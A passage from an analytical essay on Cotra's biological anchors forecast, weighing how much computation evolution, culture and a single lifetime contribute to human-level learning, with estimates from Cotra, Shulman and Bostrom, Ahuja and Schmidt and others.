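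The chicks seem to have started with an expectation that experience could not easily remove. The objection depends on this kind of inheritance, but it isn't always an advantage. The unnatural world was perfectly predictable, and a learner with fewer expectations might have learned how it worked.

Experience still matters a great deal. Chicks that grow up watching objects visibly jump from place to place do worse on tests of object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of them.

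An animal can also hatch with an expectation that isn't written in its genome. Long before it opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina. Wood and colleagues point out that each wave is a single bounded patch that moves along a connected path, much as an object does. These waves might train the brain to expect objects to do the same.

In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea. They trained small transformers, with four to six layers, on up to 160,000 images of retinal waves simulated with settings for chicks. At ten images a second, that is less than four and a half hours of activity. Before training, the networks did not respond systematically to edges, and they grouped objects by colour. Afterwards, their early layers distinguished edges at different angles, their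 later layers grouped objects by shape, and units in later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features.

If much of a newborn's equipment comes from training like this, reproducing it should take far less computation than reproducing finished wiring. Pandey and colleagues think general principles of learning can largely explain the visual system's organisation, without genes that dictate the result. But genes still build the cells that produce retinal waves and influence when the waves occur, so evolution would have supplied the training data instead of the wiring. The experiment didn't test for object permanence, and the idea that retinal waves produce it is still a guess.

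### Does a small genome mean a cheap inheritance?

A quick reply is that evolution can't have contributed much through a genome of 750 megabytes, so how much computation its search took hardly matters.

The size of the genome limits how much detailed knowledge a newborn can have, but not how hard that knowledge was to find. Suppose a lock opens to a code of 100 binary digits. The code would fit in the space of about a dozen letters of text, but there are 2^100 possible codes, or about 1.3×10^30. If the lock gives no response until the entire code is correct, trying the codes one by one takes about 6×10^29 guesses on average. At 10^15 guesses a second, this would take 20 million years.

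If we can instead check each digit separately, the lock opens after at most 100 checks, because a digit that isn't 0 must be 1. The table also includes locks whose code can be checked one block at a time.

| When the lock confirms a correct guess | Guesses needed |
|---|---|
| Only when all 100 digits are right | 6×10^29 on average |
| After each block of 50 digits | 10^15 on average |
| After each block of 20 digits | 2.6 million on average |
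| After each block of 10 digits | 5,000 on average |
| After each digit | 100 at most |

The code is equally long in every row, so its length can't explain why some searches take more guesses than others. The number of guesses depends on how often the search gets useful feedback and how many codes would open the lock. If any of a million codes opened the lock that gives no feedback, the average would fall to about 10^24 guesses.

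Evolution must have built on many partial successes. No blind search could have found a particular genome of 6 billion bits, and our ancestors' nervous systems were all good enough to survive with. But evolution's feedback was much less informative than learning whether each digit of a combination is correct. An animal's survival is a single result for its whole genome, and it depends on teeth, disease and luck as well as on learning. Some improvements to the brain may have been made up of small changes that each helped a little. Others may have needed several changes that were useless separately, which would be more like guessing several digits at once. We can't tell from the length of the genome which kind of improvement produced human learning.

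By the same reasoning, the size of evolution's search is not a direct guide to the size of the search that engineers face. Engineers can measure how well a system learns, whereas evolution could favour learning only indirectly, through survival and reproduction. Engineers might be able to check single digits where evolution had to guess whole blocks. So the example defends the objection against the argument about genome size, but it doesn't support the premise that developers will need a search that takes about as much computation as evolution's.

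Most of evolution's computation took place in lineages that died out, and whatever they had evolved was lost with them. That computation was still part of the search, just as wrong guesses are part of the work of finding a code even though none of them appears in the answer. Extinct animals were also predators, prey and competitors of the ones that survived, so they influenced which brains did well. The case for excluding their computation is stronger if most of those lineages were under little pressure to learn better, because then only a fraction of the total went into the search for a good learner.

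### Inheriting the ability to learn

Cotra's case for looking beyond a single lifetime depends mainly on how well newborns learn, rather than on what they know. Professional StarCraft players generally practise for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on the equivalent of 400,000 years of play. Cotra noted that researchers had used gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, for decades without making it dramatically better at learning from little data. She therefore doubted that they would soon write an algorithm by hand that learned as efficiently as a person. She thought they would probably need meta-learning, which means training a system to be good at learning new things, perhaps by a method much more complicated than gradient descent.

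Cotra thinks evolution did something similar. Crows, octopuses and many other animals can learn tasks that their ancestors never faced, and a dog can learn in a few months to guide a blind person. She infers that over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection improved the brain's layout, its motivation and attention, the way synapses change and the course of childhood. She thinks this happened partly because animals that learned efficiently did better.

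One of her examples gives a sense of what this might cost. She considers a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. She assumes that it would need to be somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters and a speed of 10^11 FLOP/s. With the formula she uses for the neural network anchors, the training compute is:

3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP/s × 1,700 × (3×10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2×10^25 FLOP

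This would have cost about $200 million in 2020. The last two factors multiply to about 65 billion, the number of one-hour lessons the model would need to become a fast learner. After that, learning another game would take a single hour and 3.6×10^14 FLOP. Someone who saw only that hour would underestimate the total computation by a factor of 65 billion. The objection says we make the same mistake when we look at a child. The factor is no more reliable than Cotra's assumptions about data, so it illustrates her argument but isn't evidence for it.

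Cotra argues that testing whether one learner is better than another might take about as long as an animal generation, which means months or years of experience for each test. She uses this to justify the long-horizon anchor, not to conclude that developers must repeat all of evolution's computation. The long-horizon anchor still requires at least a thousand times less computation than the evolution anchor.

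There is also evidence that people learn well for reasons other than inherited knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He accepts that evolution has given us a lot for vision, hearing and movement. He remembers that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though a child that age is mostly at home and sees little variety. But people also learn language, mathematics and programming well, and he thinks evolution probably helped much less with those. This suggests to him, especially in the case of mathematics and programming, that human learning depends less on a complicated prior (what a learner assumes before seeing any evidence) than on "something more, some fundamental thing".

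Language is the weakest of his examples, because people may have been speaking long enough for evolution to adapt the brain to it. Programming is less than a century old, so natural selection has not had time to favour a talent for it. Programming could still draw on older abilities, such as planning and following rules. But if people learned quickly only where evolution had prepared them, we would expect them to be much worse at programming than they are.

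Sutskever's point therefore counts against the idea that people learn quickly because they know so much at birth, but it does little to weaken Cotra's argument. A general ability to learn could have been evolving, through other problems, since long before there were humans, and it would help with mathematics even though mathematics is recent. Sutskever's own explanation is that people "might have just better machine learning, period", which could be what evolution's search was needed to find.

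Sutskever may still be right about what developers should look for. A researcher might come up with a single fundamental principle, whereas reproducing a large collection of inborn adjustments would probably take a lot of trial and error. Sutskever regards people as proof that machines can learn as well as people do, though he also allowed that neurons may do more computation than we think, which could make the task harder. He told Patel that he has opinions about the principle involved but can't discuss them freely, so other people have little reason to change their estimates because of them.

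The speed at which people learn mathematics may also lead us to overestimate what an individual brain can do. A student can learn calculus in a year with a teacher and a textbook, but mathematicians took far longer to develop it.

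## How much of what a person can do comes from other people?

Most of what an educated adult can do, such as calculus, relies on work that other brains did earlier. Another objection to the lifetime anchor is therefore that, if a person's abilities depend on language, tools and knowledge that many generations built up, the 10^24 FLOP of a single brain leave out the computation that earlier brains performed. This objection would hold even if evolution's search had taken no computation, because it concerns what people have taught one another.

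### Explorers in other people's homelands

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues that humans do well mainly because they learn from each other, and less because they are individually clever. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the habitats where people live.

Their main example is the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada, who had to survive winters averaging −25 to −35 °C. They sewed parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and made their boots waterproof with a complicated double stitch and needles that left holes narrower than the thread. With no wood to burn, they carved lamps from soapstone and burned seal fat in them. To catch a seal, a hunter found one of its breathing holes in the ice, covered most of it with snow and waited, sometimes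 for hours, for a bit of down over the opening to move.

In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out with two ships to find the Northwest Passage, carrying three years' food and a large library. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. According to Boyd in *Culture*, the entire crew of 129 died, mostly from starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived there for centuries. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew survived two winters on the island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds.

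In his public lecture *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich (2016) gives a similar example from Australia. The Burke and Wills expedition got stuck at Cooper's Creek, where its members couldn't fish or hunt and depended on nardoo, a local fern, and on fish from the people who lived there. Burke and Wills died. According to Kay's (2018) review of Henrich's book, also titled *The Secret of Our Success*, their companion King survived only because he made contact with local people.

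At 10^15 FLOP/s, 129 brains perform up to 8×10^24 FLOP in two years. Franklin's men therefore had about eight lifetimes' worth of computation but still failed to learn to live off the island, which a Netsilik child learned to do with less than one lifetime's worth.

Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test, however, because the men were ill, perhaps partly from lead in their tinned food, and 129 people had to feed themselves in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Amundsen's party was much smaller, which must have helped. But his case shows how quickly an outsider can learn such skills from people who already have them.

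### Lost tools

If people depend on inherited knowledge, a society that loses some of it should find it hard to replace. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, claimed that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. On his account, Tasmanians lost bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears, boomerangs and more over about 8,000 years. Mesoudi notes in *Model 9* that Henrich didn't think Tasmanians were any less intelligent or skilful than people on the mainland. He attributed the losses to Tasmania's small population, because people copy complicated skills imperfectly, and a small group has fewer experts to copy and fewer inventors to make up for what it loses.

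Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject that explanation in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Leiden University's summary of their work, *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), says the archaeological evidence doesn't show that a population's size directly affects how fast it innovates. It also says the Tasmanian record contradicts the models. Tasmanians stopped making simple bone tools, but they also made more complex things, including clothes and canoes.

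A paper plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* also went against Henrich's explanation. Planes flew further over successive generations of participants when each person could learn from one predecessor, but not when they could learn from two or four. People who learned from one predecessor improved about as much as people who worked alone, so most of the improvement in this task seems to have come from individual trial and error. The participants with more planes to study may have had too much to remember.

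Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the cultural account. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better example. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older members of the group, who knew how to make its tools. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, although they remembered that these tools had existed and could have used them to hunt caribou and catch fish in local streams. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. This is only one small group, and much of what we know about it comes from visiting explorers, but the loss is well documented and the tools were clearly useful.

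Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby instead think humans have succeeded mainly because of an unusual ability to reason about cause and effect, which lets them invent traps, weapons and medicines as they need them. In their view, learning from others makes this easier but is less important. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, found some support for both sides in a computer-based experiment in which people and simulated learners made virtual objects. Reasoning was important for innovation, but groups made more complex objects than any isolated individual could in the same time. The relative importance of reasoning and learning from others matters little for the lifetime anchor, because on either view an adult today uses many inventions that other people made.

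### Children and apes

Knowledge is useful only to someone who can take it in, and children seem to be unusually good at this from an early age. Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or understanding what a person was trying to do.

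| Average share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children were about level with the chimpanzees on physical tasks, and the chimpanzees did better at using a stick to get a reward. If humans just had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on these tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children have specialised skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that these skills help them learn everything else.

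De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, thought the comparison was unfair. A human ran every test, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children also had a parent beside them and received spoken instructions, while the apes were alone and confined. Herrmann and colleagues replied that most of these disadvantages would have affected the physical tasks too. The exception was the tester's species, but they had chosen social tasks on which apes did about equally well with humans and with other apes, where earlier research existed. The children were also shyer with the testers than the apes were. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how the apes would have done on the same tests with an ape as the demonstrator.

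I would worry more about whether the physical tasks were sensitive enough.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. If the tests can't separate monkeys from apes, equal scores for children and chimpanzees don't prove that the two reason equally well about objects.

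The tie on physical tasks also doesn't last. *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes* (Wobber, 2014) compared 48 children with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. At two, the children were ahead only on the social tasks. By four, their social lead had grown, and they were also ahead on the physical tasks, on which the apes had not improved. Early social skills may have helped the children learn about everything else, as Herrmann and colleagues would expect, but a general human advantage that takes a few years to appear would produce the same pattern.

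### The computation in all human lives

A rough upper figure for the work behind human culture comes from adding up everyone's brain activity. Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion members of our species have been born. Giving each of them a full lifetime's computation yields:

1.17×10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP ≈ 10^35 FLOP

This is simple arithmetic, and it does not match any of Cotra's six anchors. The number of births adds little uncertainty to the result. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* reports that other methods and starting dates give between 93 billion and just over 140 billion.

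The figure is too high because most people did not live for 32 years. Life expectancy at birth was probably only about 10 years for most of human history. We can correct for this with the Population Reference Bureau's birth rates. If there are 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, each birth corresponds to 12.5 years of life. Doing this for each period and adding the results gives about 2×10^12 years, or 18 years per person. This correction lowers the total by less than half, to about 6×10^34 FLOP.

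A much larger correction is needed for activity that added nothing to what later generations knew. People spend most of their time sleeping, walking, eating and repeating things they already know how to do. The essayist Venkatesh Rao guesses that, without repetition and imitation, all of human history contains only "tens of thousands of human-years" of distinct experience. The table shows how much this correction changes the estimate.

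| What counts | Years of brain activity | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A full 32 years for everyone ever born | 4×10^12 | 10^35 |
| The years people actually lived | 2×10^12 | 6×10^34 |
| One in every thousand of those years | 2×10^9 | 6×10^31 |
| Rao's guess | Tens of thousands | About 10^27 |

Rao offers no calculation for his guess, which is probably too low as a measure of the work involved. Someone who tried a poisonous plant or built a boat that sank may have left no new technique behind, but their failures were part of the search. Repetition also preserved skills until someone could improve them. Still, the estimates range from 10^27 to 10^35 FLOP, so knowing how many people have ever lived does very little to establish how much computation it took to produce what they knew. Even the highest figure is a millionth of the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP, so culture alone could not justify an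 estimate that large.

### Culture as training data

The obvious reply is that children don't repeat any of this work. They learn the results from parents, teachers and books, and the 10^24 FLOP already includes the computation they use to do so. In machine learning terms, culture is training data. Producing it may have taken an enormous amount of computation, but that computation isn't part of the training compute of a system that receives the data ready-made.

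Copying can save a lot of searching. In *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016) had people design virtual arrowheads for simulated hunts, either by trial and error or by copying others. In some versions of the task, a design that was nearly right gave no useful feedback. Trial and error works poorly on such problems, but someone who can copy a good design doesn't need the feedback.

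An AI trained on text gets much of what a person learns from others, and more of it than any one person could read. It may even have an advantage over a child. Rao points out that people mostly pass on their conclusions, so a reader gets the conclusions a writer drew from twenty years' experience, without the experience itself. But self-driving cars can pool the raw records of every car's driving.

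But text leaves out some of what people know. The Polar Inuit could still talk about kayaks when they could no longer build them, and Franklin's crew evidently didn't learn to hunt seals through the ice from their library. A written description of a waterproof stitch doesn't convey how tightly to pull the thread. This matters a lot for a robot that has to sew boots, but much less for Cotra's virtual human, which works remotely. Video could also fill some of the gap. But even office work and science depend on some unwritten knowledge, such as which of a colleague's results to trust or when to give up on an experiment.

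People also write down methods without knowing why they work. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. Amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over time, so a cook who skips a step may notice nothing wrong. A text can pass on the recipe, but a learner who has nothing else won't know which steps are necessary and will find it hard to improve the method or adapt it to another plant.

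### One adult or a scientific community

Adding to culture can take much more computation than absorbing it. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how people of fairly modest intelligence, inventing and selecting ideas over many generations, can produce things far more sophisticated than a single genius could. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse designs first. A learner can skip those earlier attempts by copying the finished design, which isn't possible for something no one has discovered yet.

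If the target is one educated adult, the fact that people learn from others isn't a good reason to raise the lifetime anchor. The adult got language and mathematics from other people, and an AI can get them from text. Developers would have to supply whatever the text leaves out, as well as a learner that can use the rest. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study had grown up in close contact with humans and still didn't acquire human abilities, so access to culture isn't enough by itself. But the computation needed to produce a learner that can absorb culture belongs to the objection about evolution and shouldn't be counted again here.

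A scientific community is a different target, because it produces knowledge that isn't in anyone's training data. One lifetime is too small a reference point for its output, but all of human history is too large, since scientists also start from what earlier generations left them. A closer reference point is the computation that the community's brains perform over the period in question. A million researchers' brains, for example, perform about 3×10^29 FLOP in ten years, which is 300,000 times the lifetime anchor and less than a hundred-thousandth of the 10^35 FLOP for all of human history.

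Most of the 3×10^29 FLOP would be running compute, because developers could train one system and then run copies of it to do research. The FLOP would count as training compute only if the system had to learn to do research by carrying out long projects and finding out years later whether they had succeeded, as Cotra's long-horizon anchor describes.

The 10^35 figure would be relevant to an AI that had to rebuild human knowledge without human records, and even then it could be far too high. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and did better than earlier versions that had studied human games. It didn't need anything like the centuries of play that human experts had built on. Go has exact rules and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can get feedback millions of times. Medicine and engineering rarely offer feedback that fast,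 so existing human records are much more valuable there.

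## How much computation did evolution on Earth perform?

Cotra estimated the evolution anchor by multiplying three numbers: how long nervous systems have existed, how many animals were alive at any moment, and how much computation each animal's nervous system performed per second. Human brains account for at most about a millionth of the total. In Cotra's estimate, most of the rest comes from animals about as complex as a small worm.

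10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first number depends on when neurons appeared. Almost all animals have neurons, so Cotra assumed that the earliest nervous systems are about as old as the animal kingdom, which split from other complex life roughly 600 million years ago. That is 1.9×10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

For the other two numbers, Cotra used nematodes, a group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumed each nematode performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. Together, the nematodes would perform 10^25 FLOP/s.

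A 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander gives Cotra's total as 10^45, but her report has 10^41.

### Why worms dominate the count

A human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s, does as much computation as 10^11 of the nematodes in Cotra's estimate. There are more than 10^11 nematodes for every living person, so the world's seven billion people, who together perform 7×10^24 FLOP/s, do slightly less computation than its nematodes.

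Over the whole history of animals, nematodes have performed far more computation than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put the human population before farming at under ten million. That many brains perform less than 10^22 FLOP/s, or less than a thousandth of the nematodes' total, and our species has existed for only a tiny part of the 600 million years. Cotra thinks the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same throughout, so she treats the "average ancestor" as a nematode. The phrase is a little misleading, because only a very small share of the 10^21 animals alive at any moment could have been our ancestors, and the rest were relatives, competitors and prey.

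The length of time has little effect on the estimate. Even if we counted from the origin of life, about 4 billion years ago, and assumed the same amount of nervous activity throughout, the total would rise less than sevenfold. The number of worms matters more, since it could be ten times higher or lower. The speed of a worm's nervous system is the most uncertain of the three. If we apply Carlsmith's ranges for human synapses to a worm's 7,500 synapses, its nervous system performs between 750 and 750,000 FLOP/s. Given the uncertainty in both worm numbers and speed, the total could be anywhere from about 10^39 to 10^44 FLOP. The estimate also assumes that today's worm population is typical, because we have no count from 500 million years ago.

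Cotra says that she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought it might be too low, because cells had simpler ways of signalling before there were true neurons, and perhaps those should count. For an ancestor with very few neurons, simulating what its DNA does might also take more computation than simulating its nervous system. On the other hand, she expected researchers to improve on natural selection, which would lower the amount that a developer needs. She let these two unknown amounts offset each other instead of correcting for either, and described this as "an easy fudge". So 10^41 FLOP is both her estimate of what evolution did and her middle estimate of what training would take if this anchor is right.

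### Other ways to count

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. They started with 10^19 insects and assumed each had 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly. They considered this generous because most small insects have only a few thousand. They then multiplied the resulting 10^24 neurons by ten to allow for small crustaceans, birds, mammals and other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons alive at any time.

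The computation for each neuron depends on how closely we want to imitate it. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. A model that also divides the neuron into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that represents whole groups of neurons at once could take a hundred to a thousand times less computation than the very simple model.

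Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a computer would have to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to recreate a billion years of evolution in a single year, and Bostrom repeated this range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so the total computation would be between 3×10^38 and 3×10^51 FLOP. These totals, not the speeds, are comparable with Cotra's 10^41 FLOP.

The lower end also seems to contain a mistake. The least demanding model they describe needs 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Running 10^25 such neurons a billion times faster than real time takes 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times more than the figure they give. On their assumptions, the total should start at about 3×10^41 FLOP, which puts Cotra's estimate slightly below the corrected range instead of inside it.

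With the simple model of a single neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's method gives 3×10^44 FLOP, about 3,000 times Cotra's figure. Three differences account for this. Cotra's 10^21 worms, at 302 neurons each, have about 3×10^23 neurons in total, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's number. Her worms perform about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirtieth of what the simple model needs. The period she uses is also about a third as long. None of these differences is large for a subject this uncertain, but all three make her estimate lower.

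Counting operations on DNA gives a much larger number. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, quotes an estimate by Mahoney that assumes 10^31 cells, mostly bacteria, each with about 10^6 letters of DNA. The cells copy themselves about once every 10^6 seconds, or 12 days, which makes 10^48 copying operations over 3 billion years. The total is close to 10^50 if it also includes each step of transcribing DNA into RNA and using the RNA to build proteins. These operations aren't FLOP, because copying a letter of DNA is not the same as multiplying two numbers. Most of them also took place in organisms without neurons.

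In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) calculated an upper limit on evolution's computation from the energy Earth absorbed over a billion years, assuming that this energy produced computation as efficiently as a human does. This is an upper limit because most sunlight only warms the air, the sea and the ground, so the average joule must produce less computation on Earth as a whole than in a person. The limit is 2×10^40 FLOP if human efficiency is based on all the energy in a person's food, or 6×10^40 if it is based only on the energy that goes to the brain. Both are a little below Cotra's figure, so if they were true limits, her estimate would be too high.

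But the steps they describe give a far higher limit. Earth absorbs about 4×10^24 joules a year, or 4×10^33 in a billion years. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of absorbed energy would power 2×10^47 FLOP, more than a million times their figures. Their figures must therefore depend on further reductions, perhaps for sunlight that living things never use, and are only as reliable as those reductions.

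Energy provides a useful check on Cotra's estimate. At a human brain's efficiency, 10^25 FLOP/s would take about 200 gigawatts, which is less than two millionths of the power that Earth absorbs from the Sun. A worm may well be less efficient than a human brain, but there would be enough power even if it were much less efficient. The energy supply therefore doesn't rule out 10^41 FLOP, though it doesn't confirm it.

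| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Nervous systems of 10^21 worm-like animals for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 FLOP |
| Shulman and Bostrom, range as printed | 10^25 neurons for a billion years, in more or less detail | 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP |
| The same, with a simple model of each neuron | 10^25 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each | 3×10^44 FLOP |
| Mahoney, quoted by Yampolskiy | DNA copying in all cells for 3 billion years | 10^48 operations |
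| The same, with more of the cell's activity | DNA copying, RNA transcription and protein synthesis | 10^50 operations |
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Upper limits from Earth's energy and human efficiency | 2×10^40 to 6×10^40 FLOP |

Estimates that count only neurons differ mostly because they simulate each neuron in different amounts of detail. Including cells that have no nervous system increases the estimate the most, and better data can't settle whether to count them.

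### Does the rest of the world belong in the count?

None of the neuron counts includes anything outside the nervous system. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, thinks this is a serious omission. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, which depends on the world around it. A program that learns to play Go needs a simulated board as well as a neural network, and a seabed full of predators, food and currents is far harder to simulate than a board. Sempere doesn't know how large the error is, but says it "could range many, many orders of magnitude".

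Evolution did not have to compute the physical world in which it took place. When a fish turned too slowly to escape a predator, the water, the fish's muscles and the predator's jaws determined the outcome. Shulman and Bostrom describe this as getting a physically realistic world "for free". A developer rerunning evolution on a computer would have to calculate what the water and the jaws did, or at least enough of it to tell which fish survived.

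Whether to include the environment in the count depends on what the count is for. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish between the computation it took evolution to produce human intelligence and the computation it would take people to produce it by running an evolution-like process on computers. A count of the first can reasonably leave out the sea that fish evolved in, because the sea wasn't processing information for the fish. But a forecast of AI needs the second, and simulating the sea takes computation just as simulating the fish does.

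Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of the criticisms seems to show that Sempere's objection makes no difference to the total. It lists an addition of between 5×10^27 and at least 4×10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. This appears to conflict with an error of "many, many orders of magnitude", but the source of the figures explains how the two are consistent.

Sempere had mentioned the video game Minecraft as an example of a simple simulated world. A computer that meets the game's recommended requirements can perform about 5×10^11 FLOP/s. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied this by 10^16 seconds to get the lower figure. For the higher figure, they did the same with the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer that modeled the atmosphere and had a top speed of about 4×10^13 FLOP/s.

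So the lower figure is for one home computer running one game for the whole of animal history. If 10^21 worms shared that computer, it could perform one operation for each worm about every 60 years. The Earth Simulator, which models the weather, could perform one about every nine months. Ahuja and Schmidt don't claim that either would be enough to evolve intelligence. They spent about 20 hours trying to work out what would be, and gave up because they couldn't find a principled way to decide how much detail, space or time the simulation needed. Their small addition is the computation used by two existing simulations, while Sempere was worried about how much a simulation that worked would need, which is unknown.

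The amount changes enormously with how we share out the computers.

| Simulated surroundings, for 10^16 seconds | Additional FLOP |
|---|---|
| One Minecraft computer for the whole Earth | 5×10^27 |
| One for every 10-metre square of Earth's surface | 2.5×10^40 |
| As much computation for each worm's surroundings as for its neurons | 10^41 |
| One Minecraft computer for each worm | 5×10^48 |

Cotra's figure at most doubles under the first three rows, but the last row is 50 million times larger than her total. A worm probably doesn't need a whole game to itself, because its senses are crude and many worms can share one patch of simulated soil. Around 2020, programs that learned to play video games also used about as much computation as the games they played, which would put the surroundings in the third row. But game designers work hard to reduce the computation their worlds need, and they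 leave out anything a player won't notice.

Leaving physical effects out of the simulated world is a problem for a rerun of evolution, because natural selection can use effects that no designer would think to include. An animal might find food by a faint chemical trail, or sense the vibrations of an approaching predator through the ground. If the simulated world lacks these, no animal in it will evolve to detect them. Yampolskiy is less concerned. He considers virtual worlds like Second Life, in which users build and explore a shared 3D environment, closer to reality than one might think and certainly more complex than the early Earth. This is hard to accept, because Second Life has buildings and conversations but nothing that corresponds to the chemistry from which early life was made.

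A better reason not to worry is that intelligence may be able to evolve without a natural environment. Shulman and Bostrom think it unlikely that the best place to evolve intelligence is one that copies nature as closely as possible. They suggest an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning and problem solving more than quick reflexes or sharp eyesight, and they point out that AI programs often work in very simple settings, such as mathematical proofs or simple games. Simulating a worm's life might even take more computation than testing whether the worm learns well. If they are right, developers could leave out most of the world and many of the neurons. But the resulting estimate would be a guess about what a better-designed process could do, rather than a count of what evolution did, which is partly why Ahuja and Schmidt abandoned their attempt.

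Developers could also put their simulated brains into real robots. They would then not need to simulate the physics of the environment, because the robots would act in the physical world, as animals did during evolution. But the real world can't be sped up, so a test that takes an animal a year would take a robot a year too, and even a modest population would need a great many robots.

### Bodies, and what evolution was searching through

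*Biological Anchors External Review by Jennifer Lin* adds two more things that a rerun of evolution would need. Ahuja and Schmidt's summary lists a complex environment first, which Lin thinks might account for a significant share of the total computation. Judging by the state of virtual reality, she doesn't expect the environment to hold up progress.

She also thinks the simulated animals would need bodies, or at least the parts that connect a brain to its surroundings, such as eyes and muscles. A better brain helps an animal survive only if the animal can act on what it has worked out, so natural selection would not favor better brains in animals without bodies. Simulating bodies might take little computation if a rough model of an eye is enough, but a lot if the body has to grow and change as it did in nature.

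Her remaining requirement is the most important, and it mainly concerns which designs the search can consider rather than the amount of computation. Evolution's candidates were all the nervous systems that DNA could build, and at least one of them was a human brain. A developer has to define a different set of candidates, and Lin points out that nobody knows how to specify one that includes everything evolution tried. Brains have elaborate wiring that carries signals both forwards and backwards, their update rules are more complicated than those of artificial networks, and their structure changes over an animal's life, whereas a typical artificial network in 2020 kept the structure it started with.

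No amount of computation will find a design capable of human-like thought if the developer's set doesn't contain one. If it does, the search could still be much harder or much easier than evolution's, depending on whether small changes to a design lead to small improvements. Lin suggests measuring the size of the set and calculating how long various search methods would take to get through it. Trying every design in turn would give an upper limit. She doesn't offer a number, and it is difficult to see how anyone could until the set is defined.

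Attempts to evolve computer programs have had little success. Yampolskiy describes a system, AI Programmer, that took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and the program still contained stray characters with errors in them. A program that printed "I love all humans" took more than 6 million generations. A person could write either in under a minute. Yampolskiy reviewed the field and concluded that nobody had evolved a program from scratch that would take an average programmer even an hour to write. He thinks the main reason is that working programs are scattered among vastly more broken ones, with few gradual routes from one working program to another. DNA evidently tolerates small changes much better than computer code does. A count of evolution's FLOP doesn't include this advantage, so a developer who matched evolution's computation without it could end up with very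 little.

### Simulating every molecule

If we can't be sure which parts of nature we can leave out, we could try to leave out none. A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose took this approach, arguing that natural selection acts on DNA, which is a molecule, and that a count of neurons therefore can't be a true upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation as follows:

10^10 people × 10^28 atoms each × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60

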